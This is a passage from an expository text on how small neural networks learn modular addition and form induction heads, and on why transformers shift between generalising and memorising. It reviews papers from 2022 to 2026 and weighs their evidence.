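where p is the modulus and each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the correct answer, 11, scores 10.5. The answers 6 and 16, which are twice 3 and twice 8, score 4.75, and all the others score −1. No single neuron produces this pattern. Each contributes a signal mixed with errors, and the errors largely cancel because the shifts are evenly spread.

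Treating ReLU as squaring is a simplification, but an intervention supports it. The team trained a network with ReLU, then replaced ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with the absolute value, the square and several others, but fell to about 4 per cent, roughly chance, with x or x³. The network therefore depends on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike.

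The theory also predicts which frequency each neuron will end up with. At the start, every neuron contains a random mixture of all the frequencies. In a blog post about the theory, Chryseis Liu (2026), in *Seeking an “Effective Loss” for Grokking in Modular Addition*, gives the growth rates for one frequency in one neuron as

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

Here α and β are the strengths of the wave in the neuron's input and output weights, and D measures how far the output shift is from twice the input shift. As in system A, each layer's growth depends on the other layer, so small advantages become large ones. Suppose two frequencies are aligned (D = 0), α is √2 times β for both, and one starts 10 per cent stronger. By the time the stronger one has grown a hundredfold, it is 11 times as strong as the other. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random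 starting weights determine which frequency wins. Their proofs cover the early part of training from small starting weights.

The network grokked when they held back a quarter of the sums and added weight decay. Their account agrees with Nanda's that weight decay removes components that interfere with generalisation, but differs on other points. In this network, waves were already growing during memorisation, with too many frequencies in each neuron. The weights were also still growing when the test loss started to drop, whereas in Nanda's transformer they shrank while the circuit formed. The two networks had different architectures and training settings, so both accounts could be correct.

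The experiment gives another reason for caution about accuracy curves. Because the network adds its inputs, it gives 8 + 3 the same answer as 3 + 8. About 70 per cent of the test sums appear in the training set with their numbers in the other order. The network solved these by memorising and failed on the rest.

Chryseis Liu tested whether one number based on the theory could track generalisation, using 251 checkpoints from a single run. A score that averaged the shifts over all the neurons before comparing them was misleading, because evenly spread shifts cancel out. An alignment score calculated neuron by neuron had a correlation of 0.85 with test accuracy, but the overall size of the weights had a correlation of 0.94, and the alignment score added almost nothing beyond it. A variable can therefore be part of the mechanism and still be a poor summary of the training curve.

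### Are the clock and the pizza the same mechanism?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both algorithms are versions of a more general one. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number belongs to both sets.

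A neuron whose response is a wave can also sort numbers into groups. Modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, there are no exact groups like these, but the neuron still responds strongly to some numbers and weakly or not at all to others. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers that activate it an approximate coset. Each frequency favours a different group of possible answers, and the correct answer is the one that belongs to all the groups.

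If the neurons follow simple waves, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By the paper's formula, four random frequencies are enough at modulus 113 for the correct answer to have at least a 50% chance of outscoring every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. At a modulus 100 times larger, eight are enough. In trained clock, pizza and MLP networks, the first-layer neurons generally followed simple waves, and the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus.

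This is good evidence that the networks share a structure, but weaker evidence for the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The calculation uses only a sum of cosines like the one in the clock formula, so the original Fourier account leads to the same prediction. More specific evidence for the comparison is that networks trained modulo 66 tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus, which produce exact cosets. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception to the logarithmic pattern. They learn a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding layers or an embedding reduces the number so much.

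They compare their general algorithm to a method of searching a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, the clock and the pizza are the same at one level of description and different at another, and which level is useful depends on what a researcher wants to predict. The shared description is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus, but not to predict what happens when a researcher removes all but one circle from the embedding. When Zhong and colleagues did this, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

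## Does a sudden drop in loss show that induction heads cause in-context learning?

Researchers could work out how networks add numbers modulo 113 because the networks were small and the task was exact. Language models are much larger and do many things at once. The best-known attempt to link part of their training curve to a circuit concerns in-context learning, the use of information in the input to solve a new task without changing the weights. For example, a model that reads several English words, each followed by its French translation, can often translate the next word.

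Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large language models. Part of their evidence was that the heads form just as models become much better at using their input.

### How an induction head works

An attention head compares a query from the current position in the text with a key from each position up to that point. It then brings over information from the positions whose keys match best. An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text has already mentioned "The Dursleys", which the model reads as the tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys", and has now reached "The Durs" again:

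1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies across what it finds. The position of the earlier "leys" now also stores the fact that "urs" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "urs", and matches it against these stored predecessors. The best match is the position of "leys".
3. The induction head copies "leys" to the current position and raises its logit, so the model becomes more likely to predict it.

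Without the first step, the second layer would have nothing to match between "leys" and the later "urs". The rule also works for tokens that never appeared together in training, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by testing whether heads could continue repeated sequences of random tokens. A head can also combine what followed each earlier occurrence of a token, as *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) describes for networks trained on Markov chains.

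### Three changes at once

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. With a difference of 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

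Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss fell more steeply than before or after, leaving a small bump in the curve. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, showed none of these changes.

Predictions for single tokens fit the explanation too. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. Copying explains why the second prediction got worse, which a general improvement in language ability would not.

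But the coincidence could have another cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models might be learning to combine information across layers at this point, which would let induction heads and other useful circuits form together. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so changes that looked simultaneous could have happened at different points in training.

The measure of in-context learning is a further problem, because models could keep the same score while changing how they achieved it. The score stayed near 0.4 nats after the sudden drop in loss, and was about the same in a small two-layer model as in the largest one. But large models had already gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, so a further 0.4 nats was probably harder for them to achieve.

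### Stronger evidence in smaller models

To get evidence beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it. This let models perform the first step of the induction circuit without a previous-token head. One-layer models now showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier, as the hypothesis predicted. However, the change could also have helped any other circuit that needs to know the preceding token.

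Ablation was more specific. In small models made only of attention layers, removing induction heads showed that they were responsible for almost all in-context learning. The effect was also clear in small models with MLPs, but there an ablation cannot give the heads' exact share, because MLPs can combine the outputs of several heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. They rated their evidence as follows:

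| Models | Induction heads contribute | Induction heads contribute most |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The mechanistic evidence for large models included heads that passed the random-copying test and also did something more abstract. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another helped label pairs of words by category, and put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. These cases make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but they do not show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

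### Reddy's minimal model

Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, studied why the heads form suddenly, using a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, followed by an MLP that produced the answer. The input contained eight items, each followed by one of 32 possible labels, and then a target item to label. For new kinds of item, the network could find the correct label only by using the labeled examples in the input.

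Accuracy first rose slowly towards one in eight, as the network learned to choose from the labels in the input, and then jumped. Across six training runs of the transformer, Reddy measured how much each label attended to the item before it and how much the target attended to the correct label. Both attention patterns appeared when accuracy jumped, as expected if an induction head was forming.

Reddy then built a minimal model that replaced the attention layers with three parameters that directly controlled these patterns. The third parameter let the target attend to labels in general. The jump remained without it, so this kind of attention was not necessary for the jump in the minimal model. The two-parameter version also reproduced how the transformer's behaviour changed with the data. For example, having more kinds of item made both systems rely more on the examples and less on memorised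 labels. However, the minimal model had far more than two trainable parameters in total, because it kept the MLP, which has thousands of weights.

To explain the jump, Reddy simplified further and replaced the MLP with one parameter, ξ. For N pairs in the input and M possible labels, the equations are

y = α·e^β / (e^β + N)

z = ξ(e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

z′ = ξe^y / (e^y + 2N)

loss = ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (M − N)e^(−z′))

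Here β controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it, α controls how strongly the target attends to a label whose stored item matches, and ξ controls how strongly the output is weighted towards the labels the target attends to. All three start at zero, and at that point only ξ can grow. α has no gradient because the output doesn't yet depend on which labels the target attends to, and β has no gradient because nothing yet uses the stored items.

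As ξ grows, the network rules out the labels that are absent from the input. With N = 8 and M = 32, this lowers the loss from ln 32 (3.47) towards ln 8 (2.08). The rise in ξ produces a gradient for α, α in turn produces a gradient for β, and the two then grow rapidly together. The loss drops suddenly, as in system A, where each weight's growth depended on the other.

The equations also predict that the real transformer should often fail to learn the induction head when the input contains every possible label. The initial gradient on ξ is proportional to M − N, so in that case it is zero, and training lacks the slow first phase that leads to the induction head. Reddy trained the full transformer under these conditions, and it no longer learned the in-context solution reliably.

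This successful prediction is good evidence for the model. However, Reddy changed the data and measured attention without directly changing the transformer's attention patterns during training. The result shows that the early phase matters, but not which parts of the circuit delay the drop.

### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, did change the parts directly. They gave a two-layer attention-only transformer two labelled images of handwritten characters and then a third image to label. The labels changed at random between inputs, so memorising them was useless. Accuracy stayed at 50 per cent for a long time, while the network divided its prediction between the two labels present, and then rose quickly to 99.99 per cent.

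They used a method called clamping. From the start of training, they fixed some of the network's activations at the values that a perfect version of one step would produce, and let the network learn the rest. In System A, the equivalent is to hold w₂ at its final value of 1. The equation for the other weight becomes dw₁/dt = 1 − w₁, and w₁ then approaches 1 smoothly with no plateau. So if a part learns smoothly once everything else is in place, it probably has no further interacting parts inside it.

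Singh and colleagues kept only one head active in the second layer and supplied different parts of its circuit:

| What they supplied | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer does | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying of the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
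| Everything except copying | Smoothly |
| The first layer and copying | Almost smoothly |

They concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden drop. One carries information forward from the previous token, one matches the current item to the stored ones, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier work had focused on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy.

Clamping also explained why the timing of the drop shifted. More kinds of character and more possible labels both delayed it, with similar effects on the overall loss curve. When Singh and colleagues isolated the subcircuits, they found that more kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, and more labels did the reverse.

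Measurements at checkpoints would have missed some of this. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from ordinary training, gave each one perfect matching, and measured the loss. Copying still seemed to improve suddenly, because in ordinary training it had developed alongside the other parts. It improved smoothly only when they supplied perfect matching throughout training. Reddy's attention measurements and the restricted loss that Nanda and colleagues used for grokking have the same limitation.

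Their experiments also showed how ablation can mislead. In the full network, which had eight heads in the second layer, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, even though that head could achieve 98 per cent on its own. Removing any other head had almost no effect. The remaining heads could together make up for the loss of the strongest one, so a researcher who removed heads one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered.

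Clamping meets the fourth standard in the opening section because changing internal parts changed learning as the account predicted. However, the evidence comes from a small network and an artificial task. Some clamps also made the task easier than in ordinary training by separating information that the network would normally have to disentangle. Matching and copying were enough to solve this task, so the experiments could not show how much induction heads contribute in a language model with many other circuits.

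### From thousands of weights to three numbers

Reddy chose the parameters of the minimal model by hand. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived similar ones from a transformer's weights. They used a two-layer network on a comparable labelling task, and simplified the network by placing each layer's output beside its input instead of adding the two. If each item is a list of D numbers, the network has 28D² weights, or nearly 115,000 when D is 64.

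Muşat and colleagues proved that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever the size of D. The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the items, for instance, leaves the distribution of the training data unchanged, so it must also leave the average gradient unchanged. Only a few simple patterns of weights stay unchanged in this way, and 19 numbers, which they call pseudo-parameters, describe them all. The theorem assumes that every weight starts at zero and that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data. Networks trained on random samples ended up with weights of nearly the same form.

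The theorem does not predict which of the 19 will matter. Muşat and colleagues plotted them during training and found that only three grew large, all as the loss dropped. One made each label attend to the item before it, one made the query attend to the label with the matching item, and one sent that label to the output. Together they form an induction head, and they correspond exactly to Reddy's β, α and ξ.

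Muşat and colleagues then retrained the network with only these three parameters free to change. The loss followed almost the same course, slightly faster. This is much stronger evidence than fitting a three-parameter curve, because each parameter describes a known pattern in the weights and the experiment removes the other 16. It shows that the three are enough to produce the drop in this network. To find out whether the network needs all three, a researcher would hold one of them at zero and train the other 18.

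With only three parameters left, the team could also prove the order in which they emerge. The output parameter comes first, because even an average of everything in the input contains some of the right answer. The matching parameter comes next, and the parameter for attention to the previous item comes last. The total time for the induction head to form grows in proportion to N², where N is the number of pairs in the input. This proof needs further assumptions, including that the query always refers to the last pair.

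### Predicting the timing from the training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, took the opposite approach and ignored how the circuit forms. They trained language models with different batch sizes (B, the number of text passages per update) and context sizes (C, the number of tokens per passage). They recorded when a head first began to show the attention pattern of an induction head, and fitted this equation for the number of updates:

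U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, the equation gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the passage length reduces this to about 1,800 updates but raises the total to about 60 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, which makes the equation look somewhat better than it is. Aoyama and colleagues calculated both token counts by multiplying the predicted and observed numbers of updates by B × C, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. That shared factor would produce a high correlation even if the equation predicted the updates less well.

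Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch and context sizes themselves, so the equation describes a causal effect of these settings on when induction heads form. A further experiment held both settings constant and varied how often pairs of tokens recurred within a passage. More repetition produced stronger induction heads but did not significantly change when the heads appeared. Longer passages contain more repetition and also provide more tokens per update, and this experiment separates the two effects.

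However, like the loss law that Luo and colleagues fitted, the equation has no variable for anything inside the network, so it would look the same whichever subcircuit developed last. It predicts when induction heads form, but not what the model would be unable to do without them. A model could fit the equation perfectly while using other heads for most of its in-context learning.

The effect of context length shows why we need an account of the mechanism as well as a timing law. Longer inputs delay the induction head's formation in Muşat and colleagues' theory, but in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments they reduce the number of updates needed to form it. The theory covers only the difficulty of finding one label among more distractors. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that in ordinary text, the extra tokens and repetition outweigh this difficulty. From the timing law alone, a researcher could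 not tell that it combines opposing effects, or when the balance between them might change.

### Other heads and few-shot learning

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) challenge the original hypothesis most directly in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a compact internal representation of a task, such as "give the capital of this country".

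The researchers found function vector heads using a form of activation patching. They gave a model ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then replaced one head's output with its average output on correctly labelled examples. If the right answer became more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function vector score did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But in most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing heads with high induction scores could also remove heads that represent tasks.

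Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads, replacing each head's output with its average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, but less than removing function vector heads. They then repeated the test but spared the 2 per cent of heads that ranked highest as function vector heads, about 20 of the 1,024 heads in the largest Pythia model they used. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads. When they instead spared the top induction heads and removed function vector heads, accuracy still fell substantially.

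The difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, they had similar effects on accuracy, which helps explain why earlier studies of small models had pointed to induction heads.

The result depended even more on how in-context learning was defined. When Yin and Steinhardt used the 2022 measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the result reversed for models with 345 million parameters or more, and removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads. This gap shrank as models grew. Copying repeated names and phrases helps a model predict later tokens, but it is a different ability from working out a task from ten examples. Olsson and colleagues had drawn this distinction and chosen the loss measure because it was more general.

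In Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, the function vector heads they spared also had fairly high induction scores, so these heads may have done some of the copying after the main induction heads were removed. Singh and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in their small network. The lack of damage from removing induction heads is therefore weaker evidence than the damage from removing function vector heads.

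Yin and Steinhardt also looked at checkpoints from seven Pythia models. Induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector heads emerged around step 16,000, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared, but it kept improving long after those heads had stopped getting stronger. Many function vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

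Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads produce the first gains in few-shot learning and later give way to function vector heads, which are better at it. If so, the coincidence in 2022 was real, but it concerned the beginning of in-context learning and did not show what large models rely on by the end of training. Alternatively, the changing heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall because they divide their attention. Yin and Steinhardt think this fits the evidence less well, because removing function vector heads that were not among the top induction heads still made few-shot learning much worse.

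The stepping-stone account depends on the order of events at eight checkpoints, so it is open to the same objection as the original coincidence. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop. This would also test the earlier claim, because if few-shot accuracy still began to rise near step 1,000 in a model that could not form induction heads, those heads would not be necessary for even the first gains.

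## Can rival models fit the same shift between generalising and memorising?

Small transformers trained on many tasks can learn to use the examples in their input and later lose that ability. Researchers have explained the change as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, as a race between circuits, and as a limit on how much a network can store. These explanations predict similar curves but describe different processes inside the network.

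In each experiment, the researcher draws a fixed number of tasks, called the task diversity D, at random from a wide range of possible ones, and every training sequence comes from one of those tasks. The trained network does well only on the tasks it has seen when D is low, but also does well on new tasks from the same range when D is high. At intermediate values of D, it often generalises first and then gets worse at new tasks as it memorises the training tasks. Researchers call this transient generalisation.

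### Memorising and generalising predictors

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the change with two ideal predictors. One of the paper's tasks uses urns, each containing a different mixture of coloured balls. The network sees a series of balls drawn from one urn, each put back before the next draw, and predicts the next colour.

The memorising predictor stores the mixture of every urn used in training. It calculates the probability that each urn produced the series, then averages the urns' mixtures, weighted by those probabilities. The generalising predictor assumes only that any mixture is possible, so it counts the colours in the series and adds one to each count.

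Suppose there are only two training urns of red and blue balls, one with 80 per cent red and the other with 20 per cent. After three red balls and one blue, the memorising predictor gives the first urn a probability of 94 per cent and gives red on the next draw 76 per cent. The generalising predictor gives red 67 per cent. If the balls came from the first urn, the memorising predictor is closer to the true 80 per cent. But if they come from a new urn with 60 per cent red, then after 1,000 balls the memorising predictor still gives red about 80 per cent, while the generalising one gives it about 60.

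Researchers can calculate both predictions without looking inside a network, then measure which is closer to the network's output. Wurgaft and colleagues did this for the urns, linear regression and an item-labelling task, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks in training. After a short early period, the outputs generally matched one of the two predictions or lay between them.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

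The Bayesian model of Wurgaft and colleagues treats the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictions, M (memorising) and G (generalising):

output = p·M + (1 − p)·G

ln(p / (1 − p)) = γ·t^(1−α)·ΔL − ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β)

p is the probability a Bayesian reasoner would give to the memorising predictor after t training steps, and the second equation gives its log-odds. ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run each one. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so K_M grows with D.

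The three free parameters are α, β and γ. A larger α means that later training steps add less evidence, β controls how heavily complexity counts, and γ sets the overall weight of the evidence. The complexity term favours the simpler predictor from the start, while the loss term grows during training and favours memorising. The network therefore generalises until the two terms are equal, at

t* = [ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ·ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

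If α is 0.5, doubling the ratio in the brackets makes t* four times as long. Higher diversity increases this ratio by making the memorising predictor more complex and by shrinking ΔL. ΔL shrinks because an average over thousands of known urns is almost the same as an average over all possible ones.

The researchers tested 72 combinations of task and network settings, each covering 11 training runs. For each task, they fitted the model's parameters to 80 per cent of the combinations of training time and diversity and held back the rest. The model matched the transformers' predictions closely, with a mean R² of 0.97 in regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task. An earlier method fitted a separate weight at every point, which would need over 900 parameters for many of the 72 combinations. This model uses three, so overfitting is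 an unlikely explanation for the close match.

The model also made new predictions that the output would move towards memorising along an S-shaped curve when plotted against t^(1−α), that it would change fastest where the two predictors are equally probable, and that t* would grow faster than D. The measurements broadly agreed, but Wurgaft and colleagues tested the S shape by fitting each run with a curve whose height, steepness and midpoint could all vary. The theory fixes the height, because the output should eventually match the memorising predictor completely, yet runs with a constant learning rate often levelled off before then. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some runs closer to the theory, but the last two measurements of t* still departed from its prediction.

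The model also has some flexibility outside its three parameters. The researchers apply it only after a minimum amount of training, which they determine from the network's outputs, because otherwise it would imply that an untrained network generalises perfectly. In three of the classification settings, the compressed programs for the two predictors were about the same size at low diversity, but the transformer strongly favoured memorising. The researchers multiplied the size of the generalising program by five in those settings, which improved the fit. Copying a label from the context takes little code but may be hard for a transformer to learn, so program length can be a poor measure of learning difficulty.

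Wurgaft and colleagues write that the model's predictive power "corroborates its faithfulness". That is reasonable if faithfulness means matching the network's behaviour across many conditions, but it is not evidence that a network contains two complete predictors and a weight between them, as system B does. The same equation fitted a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads, trained on the urn task, and transformers trained on the classification task, which can use such heads to generalise. Because the equation fits networks that work in different ways, we cannot infer from a good fit how any one of them works. The researchers call their approach "top-down" and say that it gives no mechanistic account.

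### A race between two subcircuits

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, start from the parts of a network instead. Their one-layer transformer receives 100 items, each with one of two labels, followed by an unlabelled item that matches one of them. It can copy the label from the matching item or recall it from training. The network memorised labels and could not label new items when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 different items, but it learned to copy when the set had far more.

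Their minimal model assumes that two independent subcircuits do these jobs and that the network adds their outputs. An MLP memorises the labels, and an attention head copies them. Two numbers describe the head. One, also called β but unrelated to the β in the Bayesian model, controls how strongly the head attends to a matching item. The other, w, controls how strongly the labels it finds affect the answer. For a context of N items, these numbers initially change at the rates

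dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N)·w·e^β

As in system A, each number's growth depends on the other, so the head improves slowly at first and then very quickly. The MLP affects the speed through c₁, the average probability that the MLP alone assigns to the wrong label. c₁ starts at about one half and falls as the MLP memorises. c₂ also depends on the MLP and lies between 0 and 1. If the MLP gets every label right before the head has formed, c₁ reaches zero and the head stops learning.

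To find out which subcircuit wins, Nguyen and Reddy sum 2c₁ over training. If w starts at zero and β starts at a small value β₀, the head forms once this total reaches about √(2π)·N·e^(−β₀), which is 251 when N is 100 and β₀ is 0. If the network can't memorise all the items, c₁ never reaches zero, so the total keeps growing and the head always forms eventually. If the network can memorise them all, the total is limited, and the head forms only if the total reaches the threshold.

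This gives a way to tell a capacity limit from a race. In separate experiments on MLPs alone, with 500 to 50,000 items, the total was always finite and grew roughly as D^0.7. The MLPs could therefore memorise all the items, and the change with diversity came from how long memorising took. Together, the two results imply that the diversity threshold should be proportional to N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. The exponent measured in the full transformer was 1.41. Nguyen and Reddy had not fitted the predicted exponent to the transformer, so the match is strong evidence for the theory.

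Another test balanced the training data so that every sequence contained exactly 50 of each label. In ordinary sequences, one label is usually slightly more common by chance, and the correct answer is slightly more likely to be that label. According to the theory, this weak clue pushes w in the right direction at the start of training. Without the clue, far fewer networks learned to copy, as predicted.

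The theory also explains why identical training settings can produce different results. The time the head needs depends exponentially on β₀, so lowering β₀ by 1 multiplies that time by about 2.7. When the researchers trained about 250 networks with 9,666 items, each either learned to copy fairly early or did not learn it within 450,000 iterations, with few in between. The Bayesian equation gives a single value of p for each combination of training time and diversity, so it cannot describe these two groups. Averaging over the networks would hide the difference, just as averaging over learners hid individual learners' sudden jumps from psychologists.

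The two accounts also explain transient generalisation differently. In the Bayesian model, memorising replaces generalising because it has a lower loss. In Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, the MLP keeps memorising slowly after the head forms, and weight decay then shrinks w because the head is no longer needed. Without weight decay on w, the network keeps generalising. Wurgaft and colleagues saw generalisation fade without relying on weight decay, but in different tasks and networks.

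The evidence for two independent subcircuits is indirect. Nguyen and Reddy describe their minimal model as phenomenological and "not derived from" the transformer. They tested six predictions on the full transformer, but they measured its accuracy and loss, not w and β inside the network.

### Strategies that share components

In a different network, the two strategies were not independent. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reused the task from their study of induction heads, in which a two-layer attention-only transformer labels a handwritten character after seeing two labelled examples. This time, each of the 12,800 kinds of character kept its label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels as well as copy them from the input.

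Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the input to see which strategy the network was using. A network that copies from its input gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training. The network first learned to copy and later relied on memory, but it could give the remembered label only when that label appeared somewhere in the input, though the label could be attached to the wrong image. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

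Both strategies used the same second-layer heads, which found a label in the input and copied it to the output. While the network was copying from its input, first-layer heads attended to the previous token, as in an ordinary induction head. Later, they attended to their own position instead, and the second layer used the result to find the label the network had memorised for the image.

The researchers tested this by combining layers from different checkpoints, and found that the change of strategy came from the first layer. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, each version behaved much as it had before, apart from an initial plateau. When they combined the first layer from one checkpoint with later versions of the rest of the network, the network still behaved much as it had at that checkpoint.

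Ablations also showed that the memory strategy depended on the first layer. At the end of training, the network scored 98.7 per cent on a test that required memory, where guessing scores 50 per cent. Accuracy fell to 57.5 per cent without the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, which determine where the heads attend, and to 59.3 per cent without its contribution to the values, the information the heads copy. This dependence was not inevitable, because a one-layer network can learn the same strategy.

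Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition". They found that, in their setup, copying could not emerge quickly on its own, only while the memory strategy was slowly developing. Slowing the memory strategy would help copying if the strategies only competed, but where they share parts it could also delay copying.

This shows that Nguyen and Reddy's assumption cannot be taken for granted in other networks, even those whose accuracy rises and falls in the same way. It does not refute the assumption for their own network, where the MLP received all the information it needed to memorise without the attention head, whereas a transformer without MLPs has to use its attention heads for both strategies.

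### Four circuits for one task

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, the most complete study of this shift, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) combine minimal models with circuit tracing and training-time interventions. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which move between a fixed set of states (10 here) with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Task diversity is the number of chains used in training.

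A network can use two kinds of information from a sequence: how often each state appears, or how often each state follows each other state. It can use either kind to identify a chain it has memorised or to make a prediction from the sequence alone. That makes four strategies, and Gibson and colleagues traced a circuit for each:

| Strategy | What the circuit does |
|---|---|
| Generalising from frequencies | The first attention layer averages the states in the sequence, and the first MLP turns the average into a prediction |
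| Memorising from frequencies | The first attention layer computes the same average, and both MLPs combine it with the current state to recall a chain's probabilities |
| Generalising from transitions | An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them |
| Memorising from transitions | The first MLP encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the second MLP uses the average and the current state to recall a chain's probabilities |

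They traced the circuits by ablating one connection at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. They then removed all connections outside each proposed circuit at once, and added or removed single connections to see whether any were missing or unnecessary.

Every network began by generalising from frequencies. Networks trained on few chains then memorised them, first from frequencies and then gradually from transitions. Networks trained on more chains suddenly formed an induction head and generalised from transitions. Those trained on an intermediate number of chains later switched from using the induction head to memorising.

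The circuit for memorising from transitions is the least familiar of the four. Its central part is a task vector, a compact internal representation of which chain produced the sequence:

φ = average of λ(previous state, current state)

prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

Here λ is the first MLP's code for a pair of states, and ψ is the second MLP's calculation. The first MLP is necessary because a sum of separate codes for the two states would lose their order. A long sequence that repeats ABAB and one that repeats AABB contain equal numbers of As and Bs, so the average of the sums would be almost the same for both. A code for the whole pair can distinguish them, because AA and BB never occur in the ABAB sequence.

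Gibson and colleagues tested the task vector by activation patching. They ran the network on a sequence from one chain, saved the output of the second attention layer, and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted the next state from the second sequence's current state, but used the first chain's probabilities. This is strong evidence that the vector identifies the chain, because the patch changed the predictions in the specific way this explanation implies.

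The researchers traced the memorising circuits in a network trained on 32 chains, but their account is less complete for networks trained on 64 and 128 chains. In those networks, the circuit for memorising from transitions did not perform well on its own, and restoring the performance required many more connections. Patching the task vector still worked, so these networks seem to use the same general method, but with further connections between components that the circuit leaves out.

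The experiments also showed that different mechanisms can produce the same strategy. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to attend equally to the whole sequence, which prevents an induction head from forming. A network with a large enough internal representation still went through all four strategies, and it generalised from transitions by storing their statistics in a task vector. A researcher could not tell from the strategy at each stage alone whether the network was using an induction head.

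### Why the induction head forms suddenly

Gibson and colleagues built a simplified attention-only transformer to explain the sudden switch to the induction head. Training mainly changed two of its parameters: δ, for attention to the previous state, and β, for matching the current state to earlier ones. Both grow slowly at first, because of weak statistical patterns in the data, and the loss falls sharply once they are large enough.

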